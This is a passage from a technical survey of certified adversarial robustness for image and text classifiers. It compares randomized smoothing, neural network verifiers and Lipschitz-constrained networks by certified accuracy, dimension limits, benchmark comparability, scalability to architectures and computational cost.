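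Smoothing keeps its advantage on ImageNet at an L-infinity radius of 2/255, which requires certification at an L2 radius of 3.04. Salman and colleagues certified 17% of images at an L2 radius of 3.5, more than Exp-IBP certifies at an L-infinity radius of 1/255. An L-infinity radius of 4/255 requires an L2 radius of 6.1 and a noise level σ of at least 1.6. With σ = 2.0, the best method that Shpilevskiy and colleagues tested classified only 32% of images correctly without any attack.

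The most obvious missing comparison is on Tiny-ImageNet. To certify an L-infinity radius of 1/255 there, a smoothed classifier would need an L2 radius of 0.43, the same as for 2/255 on CIFAR-10. Smoothing certifies more than half of the test images at an L2 radius of 0.5 on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so it would probably beat CC-IBP's certified accuracy of 26.4% on Tiny-ImageNet.

### The dimension limit

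When smoothing uses Gaussian noise and converts the certified L2 radius to an L-infinity radius, the required noise grows with √d, where d is the input dimension. Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise distributions might suit other norms, and some do suit L1. For L-infinity, Blum and colleagues proved that no distribution avoids this growth if the guarantee must hold for every base classifier.

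The three-step proof assumes that, for every base classifier, the smoothed prediction stays the same within L-infinity radius ε whenever the top class leads the runner-up by more than δ in the vote.

1. Shifting the noise by any perturbation in the ball can change the probability of any event by at most δ. If some region's probability changed by more, a base classifier built from that region could have a lead above δ at x and an exact tie at the shifted point.
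2. Noise that changes so little must be spread out. In one dimension, divide the line into intervals as long as the shift. Shifting the noise moves each interval's probability to its neighbour, so no two intervals can differ by more than δ. Since some intervals far out have almost no probability, none can hold more than δ.
3. The L-infinity ball is a cube, and its corners are ε√d from the centre. At least d/2 directions of nearly that length are perpendicular to one another. For d = 4, the directions (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1) all qualify. The noise has to be spread out along each of them.

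Adding up the spread over these directions gives a lower bound on the average noise variance per pixel value:

variance ≥ (ε²·d/800) · (1 − δ)/δ².

At a fixed ε, the standard deviation of the noise must therefore grow in proportion to √d. Blum and colleagues also showed that this holds for 99% of the pixel values, so large noise cannot be confined to a few of them. They conclude that Gaussian noise with the conversion is almost optimal. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, reached a similar result for noise drawn independently for each pixel from the same distribution.

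The theorem describes how the required noise grows with d, but it gives a much weaker bound for any particular dataset. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and a lead of 0.5, the formula gives a minimum standard deviation of only 0.087, while Gaussian smoothing needs 2.58 to guarantee the prediction. Blum and colleagues did not try to optimise the constant, so the true minimum could be anywhere between these figures. Smoothing's weak results at 8/255 are evidence about Gaussian noise and current networks, but the theorem does not prove that they are unavoidable at this image size.

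More noise per pixel also does not always reduce accuracy. Blum and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 by 32 pixels to 48 by 48 and 64 by 64, raised σ from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24, and trained a network for each size. The three curves of certified accuracy against L-infinity radius were similar, which they took as support for the √d rule. Quadrupling the number of pixels did little harm even though the noise doubled, because averaging over the extra pixels cancels the extra noise, as it does on ImageNet. Their prediction that noise will eventually overwhelm the image is therefore more convincing for details that stay a few pixels wide than for shapes that grow with the image.

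Blum and colleagues suggest reducing the dimension before smoothing, for example with principal component analysis, which keeps only the directions in which images vary most, but they did not test this. The benefit of a linear reduction is doubtful, because an attacker who brightens every pixel by ε moves the image by the full ε√d in the direction of overall brightness, and a reduction that suits photographs would almost certainly keep that direction.

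The theorem does not cover certificates that use more than the votes, such as Delattre and colleagues' use of the base network's Lipschitz constant, because these no longer have to hold for every base classifier. It also does not cover deterministic methods, which certify one particular network. Deterministic methods have their own dimension problem, a 1/(2d) limit on L-infinity Lipschitz networks without sorting, which shrinks even faster than 1/√d. Zhang and colleagues avoided this limit by changing the neurons. Smoothing accepts any base classifier, so it has to allow for the worst one.

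## Why published certified accuracies are hard to compare

The certified accuracies in the last two sections come from many research groups, which tested on different numbers of images, tuned their models differently and trained on different data. The effects of these differences are too small to explain the largest gaps, such as smoothing's lead on ImageNet, but they can easily change the ranking of methods within a few points of each other.

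### How the main leaderboard works

The field's main leaderboard accompanies the survey by Li and colleagues, which prints the five highest certified accuracies for each dataset, norm and radius from peer-reviewed papers up to August 2022. An online version also lists preprints, in grey, and anyone can submit a result by sending the maintainers a proposed edit to its data file (a pull request).

The leaderboard takes its figures from the papers. Where a paper has no suitable table, the maintainers sometimes read the number off a plot, which is why the leaderboard lists Cohen and colleagues' result on CIFAR-10 at an L2 radius of 0.25 as 60%, although the usual published figure is 61%. For high-probability certificates, the maintainers accept only results with at least 99.9% confidence (α ≤ 0.001). They state no rule about the number of test images, the choice of σ or the training data, though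 comments beside some entries mention extra data.

Several of the rankings are misleading without these comments. On MNIST at an L2 radius of 1.58, the top entry is a deterministic 73.0%, from a classifier that compares each image with stored examples and is not a neural network. A smoothing method is second with 70.7%, but at a radius of 1.75. Its certified accuracy at 1.58 must be at least as high, so it may be ahead. Another entry in the same table, at 69.8%, carries a warning that its certificates consider only the class with the second-highest score. A class with a lower score at the input can overtake the winner first if its score rises faster, so some of these certificates may be false.

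CHORD LiResNet ranks first on the leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255, with 78.1% certified accuracy. Carlini and colleagues certify 79.3% at the larger radius of 0.25, and therefore also at 36/255, but the maintainers leave such results out of the smaller-radius ranking to avoid duplication. A reader who misses their note about this would conclude that deterministic methods lead at 36/255. LipNeXt and BRONet are also missing because the newest entries date from 2024.

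Comparison tables in different papers can also give different certified accuracies for what seems to be the same network. In the CHORD LiResNet paper, Hu and colleagues list an SLL network with certified accuracies of 65.8%, 58.4% and 51.3% at the three standard radii on CIFAR-10. In the LipNeXt paper, Hu and colleagues list what appears to be the same network, with the same ordinary accuracy of 73.3%, at 64.8%, 55.7% and 47.1%. The later figures may reflect a correction. They change which network has the highest certified accuracy at 108/255 among those trained without generated images, from SLL to AOL, which has 49.0%.

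### Test subsets and sampling error

Brau and colleagues define robust accuracy as a probability over all the images a classifier might meet, so a certified accuracy measured on a test set is only an estimate. For a certified accuracy p measured on n randomly chosen images, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n).

Smoothing needs so many runs per image that researchers rarely certify a whole test set. According to the LipNeXt paper, most evaluations use at most 1,000 images. The CHORD LiResNet paper describes 500 images, or 1% of the ImageNet validation set, as typical. Lipschitz networks are fast enough to certify all 50,000 images. The table gives the margin of error for a certified accuracy near 50%, where it is largest.

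| Test images | Margin in points | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±10 | Hedayatnia and colleagues on ImageNet |
| 250 | ±6 | Shpilevskiy and colleagues on ImageNet |
| 500 | ±4 | Salman and colleagues on ImageNet |
| 1,000 | ±3 | Upper end of most smoothing evaluations |
| 10,000 | ±1 | Full CIFAR-10 test set |
| 50,000 | ±0.4 | Full ImageNet validation set |

Carlini and colleagues' 54.3% on ImageNet at radius 1.0 has a margin of error of about 3 points if it came from 1,000 images, and DensePure's 67.0% has a margin of about 9 points if it came from only 100. With those sample sizes, the 12.7-point difference between them would be slightly more than chance alone could easily produce, but chance could easily produce the three-point difference between DensePure's result and that of Hedayatnia and colleagues.

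This error is much larger than the one that α controls, which is the error the leaderboard's 99.9% rule limits. On 500 images, α = 0.001 allows an average of at most 0.5 false certificates, while the choice of images can change the result by about 22 images in either direction.

Sampling error matters less when two methods run on the same images, because images that both or neither certify don't affect the difference. For example, Hedayatnia and colleagues' gain on CIFAR-10 at radius 1.0 was 19 images out of 500. If the two classifiers had run on separate samples, a difference of up to about 31 images could easily be chance. On the same sample, a difference of 19 is significant if the classifiers disagreed on fewer than about 94 images. Readers can't calculate the number of disagreements from the two certified accuracies, so papers would have to publish it or release their results for each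 image.

### Several models in one row

A row in a smoothing table usually combines results from several classifiers, because researchers report the best σ at each radius. Cohen and colleagues' best results on CIFAR-10 include 61% at radius 0.25 and 14% at 1.5, but their model with σ = 0.5 gets only 55% and 8% at those radii.

Choosing the noise level σ on the test images also inflates the result slightly, because the chosen σ scores highest partly by chance. With three equally good noise levels and 500 images, the inflation would be at most about two percentage points on average. It is much smaller when one noise level is clearly the best.

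Papers on Lipschitz networks also report results from different models. LipNeXt's two ImageNet results come from separate models, each trained for radii up to 1.5 times its test radius. CHORD LiResNet's CIFAR-10 results come from models with different ordinary accuracies, which the next table shows in brackets after each certified accuracy.

| Method | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
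| Carlini and colleagues | 79.3 (91.2) | 65.5 (91.2) | 35.5 (81.5) |
| Salman and colleagues, extra data | 74.9 (84.3) | 63.4 (80.1) | 39.6 (62.2) |
| CHORD LiResNet | 69.5 (87.0) | 52.2 (74.3) | 35.1 (68.1) |

At radius 1.0, CHORD LiResNet appears to match Carlini and colleagues' model, but its ordinary accuracy is 13 points lower. Salman and colleagues' model has the highest certified accuracy of the three and the lowest ordinary accuracy. Which model is preferable depends on how often attacks happen, and ranking by certified accuracy alone amounts to assuming that every input is attacked. If every attack on an uncertified image succeeds, Salman and colleagues' model gets more inputs right than Carlini and colleagues' only when the attacker perturbs more than about 82% of inputs.

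### Training data

The two families also use different extra data, mainly through pretrained networks for smoothing and generated images for Lipschitz networks. Generated images often change certified accuracy more than the choice of method does. The next table, compiled from two tables in the LipNeXt paper, shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 for five ways of building a 1-Lipschitz layer. The original networks have 18 to 236 million parameters, and the later ones have 59 to 83 million.

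| Layer | Original network, real images only | Later network, with generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 61.4 | 77.7 |
| SOC | 62.6 | 78.2 |
| LOT | 64.3 | 76.4 |
| SLL | 64.8 | 76.8 |
| BRO | 70.6 | 78.3 |

In the original results, the best and worst layers are nine points apart. With similar network sizes and generated images, the gap shrinks to two points and the order changes, as Cayley moves from last to third. Much of the apparent progress in layer design between 2021 and 2025 therefore came from larger or better networks and more training data. BRO's network has 68 million parameters in both columns, so its gain of 7.7 points better isolates the effect of generated images.

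Results also depend on how researchers produce and use the images. Hu and colleagues tested this on CHORD LiResNet by changing one part of the process at a time and measuring certified accuracy at 36/255.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 69.2 | 39.0 |
| Equal parts real and generated, older generator | 75.6 | 46.5 |
| Better generator | 76.1 | 47.3 |
| Better generator, least convincing fifth removed | 76.5 | 48.5 |
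| Same, with three generated images per real one | 78.1 | 50.1 |

Two papers that both report "generated data" can differ by more than two points on CIFAR-10 for that reason alone. The label can also obscure the use of outside data, because the classifier that removed unconvincing images was trained on 940 million other photographs. The classifier contributed only 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 on CIFAR-100.

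Differences in training data can also change which family does better in a comparison. Hu and colleagues report that CHORD LiResNet, trained with generated images, reaches 69.5% certified accuracy at radius 0.25, higher than five of the smoothing results in their table. None of those five used generated images. The LipNeXt paper lists the same architecture without them at 69.8% for radius 36/255 and 56.3% for 72/255, which suggests about 59% at 0.25, enough to beat only one of the five.

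### Certifying the same network both ways

All of these comparisons test a certifier together with the network its developers trained for it. A cleaner experiment is to certify the same network with both methods, as Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) did in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* for networks that assign a class to every pixel of an image. They computed a lower bound on the share of pixels that stay correctly labelled under the worst L2 perturbation of length ε.

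The Lipschitz certificate relies on the fact that an attacker has only one perturbation for the whole image. A perturbation of length ε can change the network's complete output by a vector of length at most L·ε. Flipping a pixel requires a change of some minimum length in that pixel's outputs, and the squares of these lengths can sum to at most (L·ε)². If four pixels each have a certified radius of 0.06, an attack of length 0.1 might flip any one of them, but at most two together, because 2 × 0.06² is less than 0.1² and 3 × 0.06² is more.

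For smoothing, Massena and colleagues used SegCertify, an existing method that certifies pixels one by one, corrects for the large number of statistical tests, and abstains where the vote is not clear enough. They counted abstentions as errors.

An initial comparison on street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset used two different networks, both based on the standard DeepLabV3 architecture. One was Lipschitz-constrained, and the other was unconstrained and trained on noisy images for smoothing. The smoothing results, from SegCertify, cover only 100 images, while the Lipschitz results cover the whole test set.

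| ε | Lipschitz bound | Smoothing, 60 samples | Smoothing, more samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 81.8 | 53.5 | 83.1 (80 samples) |
| 0.17 | 77.3 | 38.9 | 84.8 (120 samples) |

The ranking depends on the number of noisy copies. Smoothing is far behind with 60 and ahead with slightly more.

This comparison can't show whether smoothing did better because its certificates are tighter or because its network is more accurate. Massena and colleagues therefore applied both methods to a single Lipschitz network, trained to outline pets in images of 128 by 128 pixels, with ε = 0.1. They tuned σ separately for each number of samples. Smoothing needed more than 1,000 samples to beat the Lipschitz bound, and was then about 2,000 times slower per image.

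With different networks, 80 samples had been enough for smoothing to overtake the Lipschitz bound, so much of smoothing's advantage on Cityscapes probably came from the unconstrained network's higher accuracy. But the two experiments also used different datasets and image sizes. The second used α = 0.01, which is too lenient for the leaderboard, and a stricter α would have required even more samples. Smoothing eventually overtook the Lipschitz bound there too, so the bound underestimated the network's robustness.

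The result may not carry over to classifiers, because a classifier makes only one prediction per input, so the Lipschitz certificate can't benefit from an attack budget shared across predictions. The closest test on a classifier is a 2023 experiment by Delattre and colleagues with a 5-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-10. Smoothing did better than the Lipschitz bound at radii 0.14 and 0.25 and worse at 0.5, but the experiment used a formula that understates what smoothing can certify.

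Li and colleagues benchmarked more than 20 approaches, but evaluated deterministic and smoothing methods separately because their certificates mean different things and apply to different kinds of model. They ran the deterministic verifiers on a shared set of trained networks, and scored each smoothing method together with its training. Even with identical weights, a smoothed classifier and its base network may classify different images correctly.

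The deterministic verifiers' results depended heavily on how the networks had been trained. On networks trained with CROWN-IBP, IBP and CROWN certified many images while the other verifiers failed. On larger networks, linear bounds usually did best, and most alternatives were too slow or certified almost nothing.

Li and colleagues expect the same mismatch between the two families. A network trained for smoothing predicts well on noisy images but may have many unstable neurons, which make it hard to certify with bound propagation or complete verifiers. A network trained for linear bounds has not been trained on noisy images, so its votes under noise are weak. Testing both certifiers on a single network therefore favours the one that the network was trained for. Massena and colleagues' experiment favoured the Lipschitz bound in this way, so smoothing would probably need fewer than 1,000 samples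 to overtake that bound if the Lipschitz network had also been trained on noisy images.

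## Which architectures and model sizes each method can certify

Randomized smoothing requires only a network's predicted classes, a verifier requires its weights and a way to bound every operation, and a Lipschitz certificate requires control over the network's design before training. A company that rents a classifier through an API can therefore use only smoothing, but could also try a verifier if it had the weights.

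On ImageNet, researchers have applied randomized smoothing to two combined networks, one of them a vision transformer, with 639 million parameters in total. Lipschitz networks have reached two billion parameters, but without the attention layers used in transformers. In the 2025 verification competition, the largest network had 138 million parameters, but the transformers checked for robustness to changes across a whole image had fewer than 80,000.

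### Smoothing a pretrained classifier

An ordinary pretrained classifier is unreliable on noisy images, so in 2020 Salman and co-authors proposed denoised smoothing, which puts a denoiser in front of the classifier. The denoiser and classifier together form a single function from images to classes, and the smoothing theorem applies to that function. The certificate is therefore valid even if the denoiser works badly, but the certified radius will then be small.

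Salman and co-authors still had to train the denoiser. Carlini and colleagues removed that step in 2022 by using an existing diffusion model. Such a model learns to reverse a process that gradually turns an image x into noise. After t steps of the process, the image has become

√a · x + √(1 − a) · ε,

where ε is standard Gaussian noise and a falls from nearly 1 toward 0 as t grows. Dividing by √a gives x plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation √((1 − a)/a), which is the kind of input that smoothing produces. Each noisy copy then goes through four steps:

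1. Add Gaussian noise with the chosen σ to the image.
2. Find the step t at which the diffusion process has the same noise level, and multiply the noisy image by √a for that step.
3. Run the diffusion model once to predict the noise, and subtract the prediction.
4. Classify the result with the pretrained network.

Diffusion models normally remove noise in many small steps. A single step is much faster, and Hedayatnia and colleagues add that errors accumulate over many steps. On ImageNet, they paired a diffusion model with BEiT-v2, a vision transformer. The certificate would hold without any change to either model's weights.

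#### The mismatch between denoised and clean images

Denoised images differ from the clean images the classifier learned from, and the difference grows with σ. Hedayatnia and colleagues confirmed this on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, using L2 distance and a metric designed to match human judgements of similarity.

Retraining the diffusion model could be one remedy, but it takes a lot of computation, so they retrained the classifier on the denoised images it was most likely to misclassify. To find these, they moved each image's random noise one gradient step in the direction that raised the classifier's loss. The table compares the certified accuracy, in percent, of three versions of the classifier.

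| Classifier | CIFAR-10, radius 0.5 | CIFAR-10, radius 1.0 | ImageNet, radius 0.5 | ImageNet, radius 1.0 | ImageNet, radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, unchanged | 45.2 | 23.0 | 62 | 54 | 13 |
| Retrained on denoised images | 57.0 | 42.8 | 68 | 59 | 22 |
| Retrained on the hardest denoised images | 62.8 | 46.6 | 74 | 64 | 29 |

The unchanged classifier does well on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 it certifies only 23.0% of images at radius 1.0, almost the same as the 22% that Cohen and colleagues got in 2019 by training on noisy images. Retraining on denoised images nearly doubles the CIFAR-10 figure but adds only five points on ImageNet, or five of the 100 images tested. The CIFAR-10 classifier was a ResNet-110, which is much smaller than BEiT-v2, so the difference may arise because large pretrained transformers tolerate the denoiser's mistakes better. It may also arise because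 noise does less damage to larger images. Both the network and the image size differed between the two tests, so the results cannot separate these explanations.

Smoothing can certify a model using only queries to it, but the best published accuracies depend on retraining the model, which requires access to its weights.

#### Larger transformers and other tasks

A bigger pretrained model does not remove the mismatch. In *Beyond Classification*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025) tested three sizes of DINOv2, a vision transformer that supplies image features for many tasks. They passed clean images through a diffusion model once, at a low and a high noise setting, which correspond to σ of about 0.02 and 1.0 on the usual noise schedule.

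At the high setting, classification accuracy fell by about 14 points for both the largest transformer (97.5% to 83.5%) and the smallest (94.9% to 80.6%). Performance dropped more on other tasks. For the largest model, the score for finding photographs of the same building fell from 88.9 to 66.5, and depth estimation error rose by 57%. In one example image, the denoiser removed a boat, and the model that should have outlined it returned an empty map.

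The low setting (σ = 0.02) left performance almost unchanged, but one attack still cut classification accuracy to 2.2%. This setting would also be of little use for certification, because no certified radius can exceed 0.1. Belousov and colleagues measured accuracy on clean and attacked images but did not compute certificates. Taking a majority vote over many noisy copies of each image, as smoothing does, might recover some of the lost accuracy.

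### What verifiers can handle

A verifier can handle an existing network without retraining it if the verifier has a bounding rule for every operation, though it may not finish a proof in time. α,β-CROWN has rules for convolutions, pooling, residual connections, recurrent networks and transformers, and for activations such as ReLU and sigmoid.

The annual verification competition tests verification tools on networks that research groups and companies submit. Each instance combines a network, a property to prove and a time limit. A tool settles the instance by proving the property or finding a counterexample. The time limits within one benchmark total at most six hours, and every tool runs on cloud machines of equal cost. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results for the largest networks and for those that include transformers, from Kaulen and colleagues' report on the 2025 competition.

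| Benchmark | Parameters | Input values | Instances | Proofs | Counterexamples | Share settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 17 | 1 | 100% |
| Collins Aerospace | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | 6 | 0 | 6 | 100% |
| ResNets on CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 100 | 29 | 64.5% |
| ResNet on Tiny-ImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 137 | 38 | 87.5% |
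| Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 125 | 0 | 62.5% |
| Image generators, some with transformers | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 21 | 9 | 12 | 100% |

Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The tools settled every VGG-16 instance, but some instances let the attacker change only one pixel. That leaves most neurons stable, so linear bounds stay tight even in a very large network. The 17 proofs therefore do not give a certified accuracy for VGG-16 at a standard radius. The generators are also large, but only five numbers can vary at their input, so a verifier can split that small space into pieces. For the network with the most input values, the tools found counterexamples in all six instances, so there was nothing to certify.

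The CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and transformer benchmarks allowed 100 seconds per instance. Their designers removed the images that plain linear bounds could certify, so the share of instances each tool settled understates how it would do on an ordinary test set. NNV, another tool, reported 190 proofs on the 200 CIFAR-100 instances, far more than α,β-CROWN. However, one of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, and the organisers counted 19 of the 190 proofs as wrong under one of their two scoring rules.

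Even the exact function that a network computes does not determine how hard it is to verify. One benchmark takes networks from earlier competitions and rewrites them so that they compute the same outputs with more unstable neurons. For example, a neuron that is always active simply passes on its input z. A designer can replace it with

c + max(0, z − c) − max(0, c − z),

which equals z for every c. If c lies inside the range of z, the replacement contains two unstable neurons where there were none. α,β-CROWN settled 77.7% of this benchmark, which mixes original and rewritten networks, and the next best tool settled 35.0%.

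#### Why transformers are harder

Branch and bound depends on ReLU being linear on each side of zero. An attention layer multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the image and passes the products through softmax, and neither operation becomes linear on a smaller piece of the input space. Splitting therefore reduces the error of a linear bound but never removes it, so a proof may need many more pieces.

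The competition's vision transformers were therefore tiny, with two or three layers of three attention heads each, and classified about 60% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. They used batch normalisation, which is a fixed linear operation after training, instead of the usual layer normalisation, which divides by a quantity that depends on the image. The task was to prove robustness at an L-infinity radius of 1/255, half the smaller of the two standard radii for CIFAR-10. The benchmark's designers had already removed nearly all images on which an attack succeeded, so most of the 75 unsettled instances are probably robust but too hard to prove in 100 seconds. The second-best tool settled 41.5% of the benchmark.

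### Why attention has no Lipschitz constant

Brau and colleagues identify attention as the one standard layer that is not Lipschitz. An attention layer takes in tokens, which are lists of numbers that represent patches of an image or pieces of text. For each token, the layer computes a dot product with every token, uses softmax to turn these products into weights that add up to 1, and returns the weighted average of all the tokens.

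Suppose there are only two tokens, each a single number, t and c, and all the layer's learned weights are 1. The output for the first token is then

(1 − w) · t + w · c, where w = 1/(1 + e^(t² − tc)).

At t = 0, the two weights are equal, the output is c/2, and the slope of the output with respect to t is 1/2 + c²/4. This slope is 25.5 for c = 10 and about 2,500 for c = 100. Since c can be any number, the slope has no upper limit, so the layer has no finite Lipschitz constant. This happens because t affects the output through the weights, and a change in the weights changes the output more when the tokens are far apart.

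The slope has a maximum over real images because pixel values stay between 0 and 1, and a designer could also cap the size of the tokens. But a 1-Lipschitz layer would have to divide its output by that maximum everywhere. In the example with c = 10, it would divide by at least 25.5, even at t = 1, where the slope is only about 0.009. The scaled-down layer would pass on very little of the signal for most inputs, which would shrink the margins.

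LipNeXt avoids the problem by replacing attention with shifts. Hu and colleagues took the idea from research on unconstrained networks, where simple operations without learned weights can mix information between positions almost as well as convolutions. But LipNeXt moves information in a fixed pattern, whereas the positions that attention combines depend on the image. LipNeXt also cannot start from the weights of a pretrained transformer.

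### How LipNeXt scales

According to Hu and colleagues, most earlier Lipschitz networks had at most 32 million parameters. The larger ones gained little from size alone. An SLL network with 1.1 billion parameters certified 23.2% of Tiny-ImageNet images at an L2 radius of 36/255, while a LipNeXt network with 64 million parameters certified 32.0%.

Numerical problems also held back larger models. Training is fastest with 16-bit numbers, but LiResNet sometimes overflowed in that format on ImageNet. BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers, which the standard training software does not support at that precision. LipNeXt needs only matrix multiplications and shifts, which work in 16 bits.

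To study scaling with less computation, Hu and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on 400 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The next table compares widening the network at a fixed depth of 32 blocks with deepening it at a fixed width of 2,048 channels. Each row doubles the number of parameters. The figures are ordinary accuracy, then certified accuracy at radius 1.0, in percent.

| Parameters | Width at depth 32 | Ordinary / certified | Depth at width 2,048 | Ordinary / certified |
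|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | 1,024 | 40.5 / 22.9 | 8 | 30.7 / 22.4 |
| 128 million | 1,456 | 43.5 / 24.5 | 16 | 43.5 / 24.7 |
| 256 million | 2,048 | 45.8 / 26.2 | 32 | 45.8 / 26.2 |
| 512 million | 2,896 | 48.5 / 28.2 | 64 | 47.0 / 26.9 |
| 1 billion | 4,096 | 51.7 / 30.0 | 128 | 47.5 / 26.8 |

Each doubling of model size through added width raised certified accuracy by 1.6 to 2.0 points, with no sign of slowing. Doubling it through added depth helped less each time, and the last doubling did not help at all. The ordinary accuracy of 30.7% for the shallowest network may be a misprint, because its certified accuracy is only 2.3 points below that of the next-shallowest network.

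The evidence against depth is weaker than it looks in the table. Hu and colleagues separately compared networks of different shapes, all with one billion parameters.

| Depth | Width | Ordinary accuracy | Certified at radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8,192 | 49.5 | 28.6 |
| 16 | 5,792 | 50.4 | 29.2 |
| 32 | 4,096 | 51.7 | 30.0 |
| 64 | 2,896 | 51.2 | 29.6 |
| 128 | 2,048 | 50.1 | 28.9 |

The network with 128 blocks and 2,048 channels appears in both comparisons, with a certified accuracy of 26.8% in one and 28.9% in the other. That 2.1-point difference is larger than the gain from any doubling achieved by widening the network. If the higher figure is right, going from 32 to 128 blocks added 2.7 points. Hu and colleagues conclude that 32 blocks are best for a fixed number of parameters, but results across all the shapes differ by at most 1.4 points, so the number of blocks matters little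 between 8 and 128.

On all 1,000 classes, doubling the network from one to two billion parameters raised certified accuracy by 1.3 points at radius 1.0 and 0.9 points at 36/255. At radius 1.0, the one-billion network's certified accuracy was 30.0% with 400 classes and 21.1% with all 1,000, so adding the other 600 classes lowered it by about nine points. At the rate of improvement in the 400-class experiments, making up that difference would take about five doublings in size.

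### Text models

A certificate for text has to cover changes such as a replaced word or an inserted character, which norm balls around pixel values do not describe.

The verification competition included a benchmark that verifies a small classifier on top of a language model, Sentence-BERT. Sentence-BERT turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the classifier uses 30 numbers to decide, for instance, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The benchmark's designers generated many rewrites of each sentence by changing characters, words or the whole phrasing, and took the smallest box that contained the numbers for all the rewrites. The verifier had to prove that the classifier gives the same answer throughout the box. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 instances within the limit of 20 seconds each, with 433 proofs and 647 counterexamples.

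These proofs cover much less than the whole system. They do not cover the language model, and a rewrite that the designers did not generate may fall outside the box. A counterexample is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence.

Smoothing can certify against word replacements directly if it hides words at random instead of adding Gaussian noise. Suppose a classifier is given only 4 randomly chosen words of a 20-word sentence each time, and the vote is taken over many such selections. Each word appears in 20% of the selections, so replacing one can change at most 20% of the votes. If the winning class has 75% of the vote, it keeps at least 55%, which certifies the prediction against any one-word replacement. Replacing two words can affect 37% of the votes, which is enough to overturn that majority. This method works for a language model of any size, but the model has to classify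 the sentence from four words.

Lipschitz bounds can also apply to text if distance means the number of inserted, deleted or replaced characters. For example, a network might score every run of three neighbouring characters between 0 and m for each class, then add up the scores. Inserting a character creates three new runs and breaks up at most two old ones, so a class's total changes by at most 3m. The same limit holds for deleting or replacing a character. The gap between two classes can therefore change by at most 6m per edit, and a margin of 13m certifies the prediction against any two edits. As with images, the bound requires a network built for the purpose, and this one cannot use the order of runs that are far apart.

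## What certification and prediction cost

Smoothing can certify larger pretrained models than deterministic methods can, but it needs far more computation for each prediction. Certification can add work in training, in issuing a certificate for an image, and in making an ordinary prediction. An operator may choose to certify only a test set in advance and issue no certificates in use, but cannot avoid the work of prediction. A verified network or a 1-Lipschitz network needs one run per prediction, while a smoothed classifier needs about 100 because it takes a majority vote, even when nobody requests a radius.

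### Measured times

The table gives times per image. Smoothed predictions use 100 noisy copies of the image, and smoothed certificates use 100,000, except in the last smoothing row, which uses 10,000. Times marked ≈ are calculated from a published speed.

| Method | Network and hardware | One prediction | One certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | ResNet-110, CIFAR-10, RTX 2080 Ti | ≈ 0.015 s | 15 s |
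| Smoothing | ResNet-50, ImageNet, RTX 2080 Ti | 0.15 s | 110 s |
| Smoothing with a diffusion denoiser | CIFAR-10, A100 | ≈ 0.12 s | ≈ 2 minutes |
| Smoothing with a diffusion denoiser | ImageNet, A100 | ≈ 5 s | ≈ 8 minutes |
| Bound propagation (CROWN) | Over 10,000 neurons, one processor core | One run | About 1 minute |
| Complete verifier (α,β-CROWN) | CIFAR-100 ResNets, cloud machine | One run | Up to the 100 s limit |
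| Lipschitz network | 5-Lipschitz network, CIFAR-10 | 0.004 s | The same run |

The first two rows come from Cohen and colleagues. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) reports the same 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 on a different machine. Certifying a million ImageNet-sized images a day at 110 seconds each would take about 1,270 graphics cards, while predicting their classes at 0.15 seconds each would take two.

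The diffusion rows come from *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022), which reports processing 825 noisy CIFAR-10 images per second. At that rate, certifying the 10,000 test images at one noise level would take about two weeks on one A100. For ImageNet, the paper gives an ambiguous latency of 1.5 seconds per image at a batch size of 32. The table assumes that 1.5 seconds is the time for a whole batch, which seems much more likely. If each image took 1.5 seconds, one certificate would take over four hours, and the paper's 1,000 test images would take 174 days at each noise level.

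A verifier's running time depends on the image. Interval bounds take about as much computation as two runs of the network, while branch and bound can use up the whole time limit. In the competition's vision transformer benchmark, the 75 unsettled instances would together have taken about two hours if each ran to its limit. Brau and colleagues consider even the faster, incomplete verifiers too slow for soft real-time systems, which can tolerate only an occasional late answer.

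### How the number of samples grows with the radius

Most of smoothing's cost comes from the number of samples, which depends on the radius in units of σ. To certify a radius r, CERTIFY needs a lower bound on the winner's vote share of at least p = Φ(r/σ). If all n votes agree, that bound is α^(1/n). Setting it equal to p and solving for n gives

n = ln(1/α) / ln(1/p).

This is the minimum, since any dissenting vote raises the number. The table uses α = 0.001 and Cohen and colleagues' speeds.

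| Radius | Vote share needed | Samples | Time, CIFAR-10 | Time, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 0.841 | 40 | 0.006 s | 0.04 s |
| 2σ | 0.977 | 301 | 0.05 s | 0.3 s |
| 3σ | 0.99865 | 5,100 | 0.8 s | 6 s |
| 4σ | 0.99997 | 218,000 | 33 s | 4 minutes |
| 5σ | 0.9999997 | 24 million | 1 hour | 7 hours |

Cohen and colleagues give about 100,000 samples for a radius of 4σ, which is the right order of magnitude but less than half the exact figure. The number of samples needed grows 43-fold from 3σ to 4σ and 110-fold from 4σ to 5σ, because the tail of the normal distribution shrinks roughly as e^(−t²/2), where t is the radius divided by σ.

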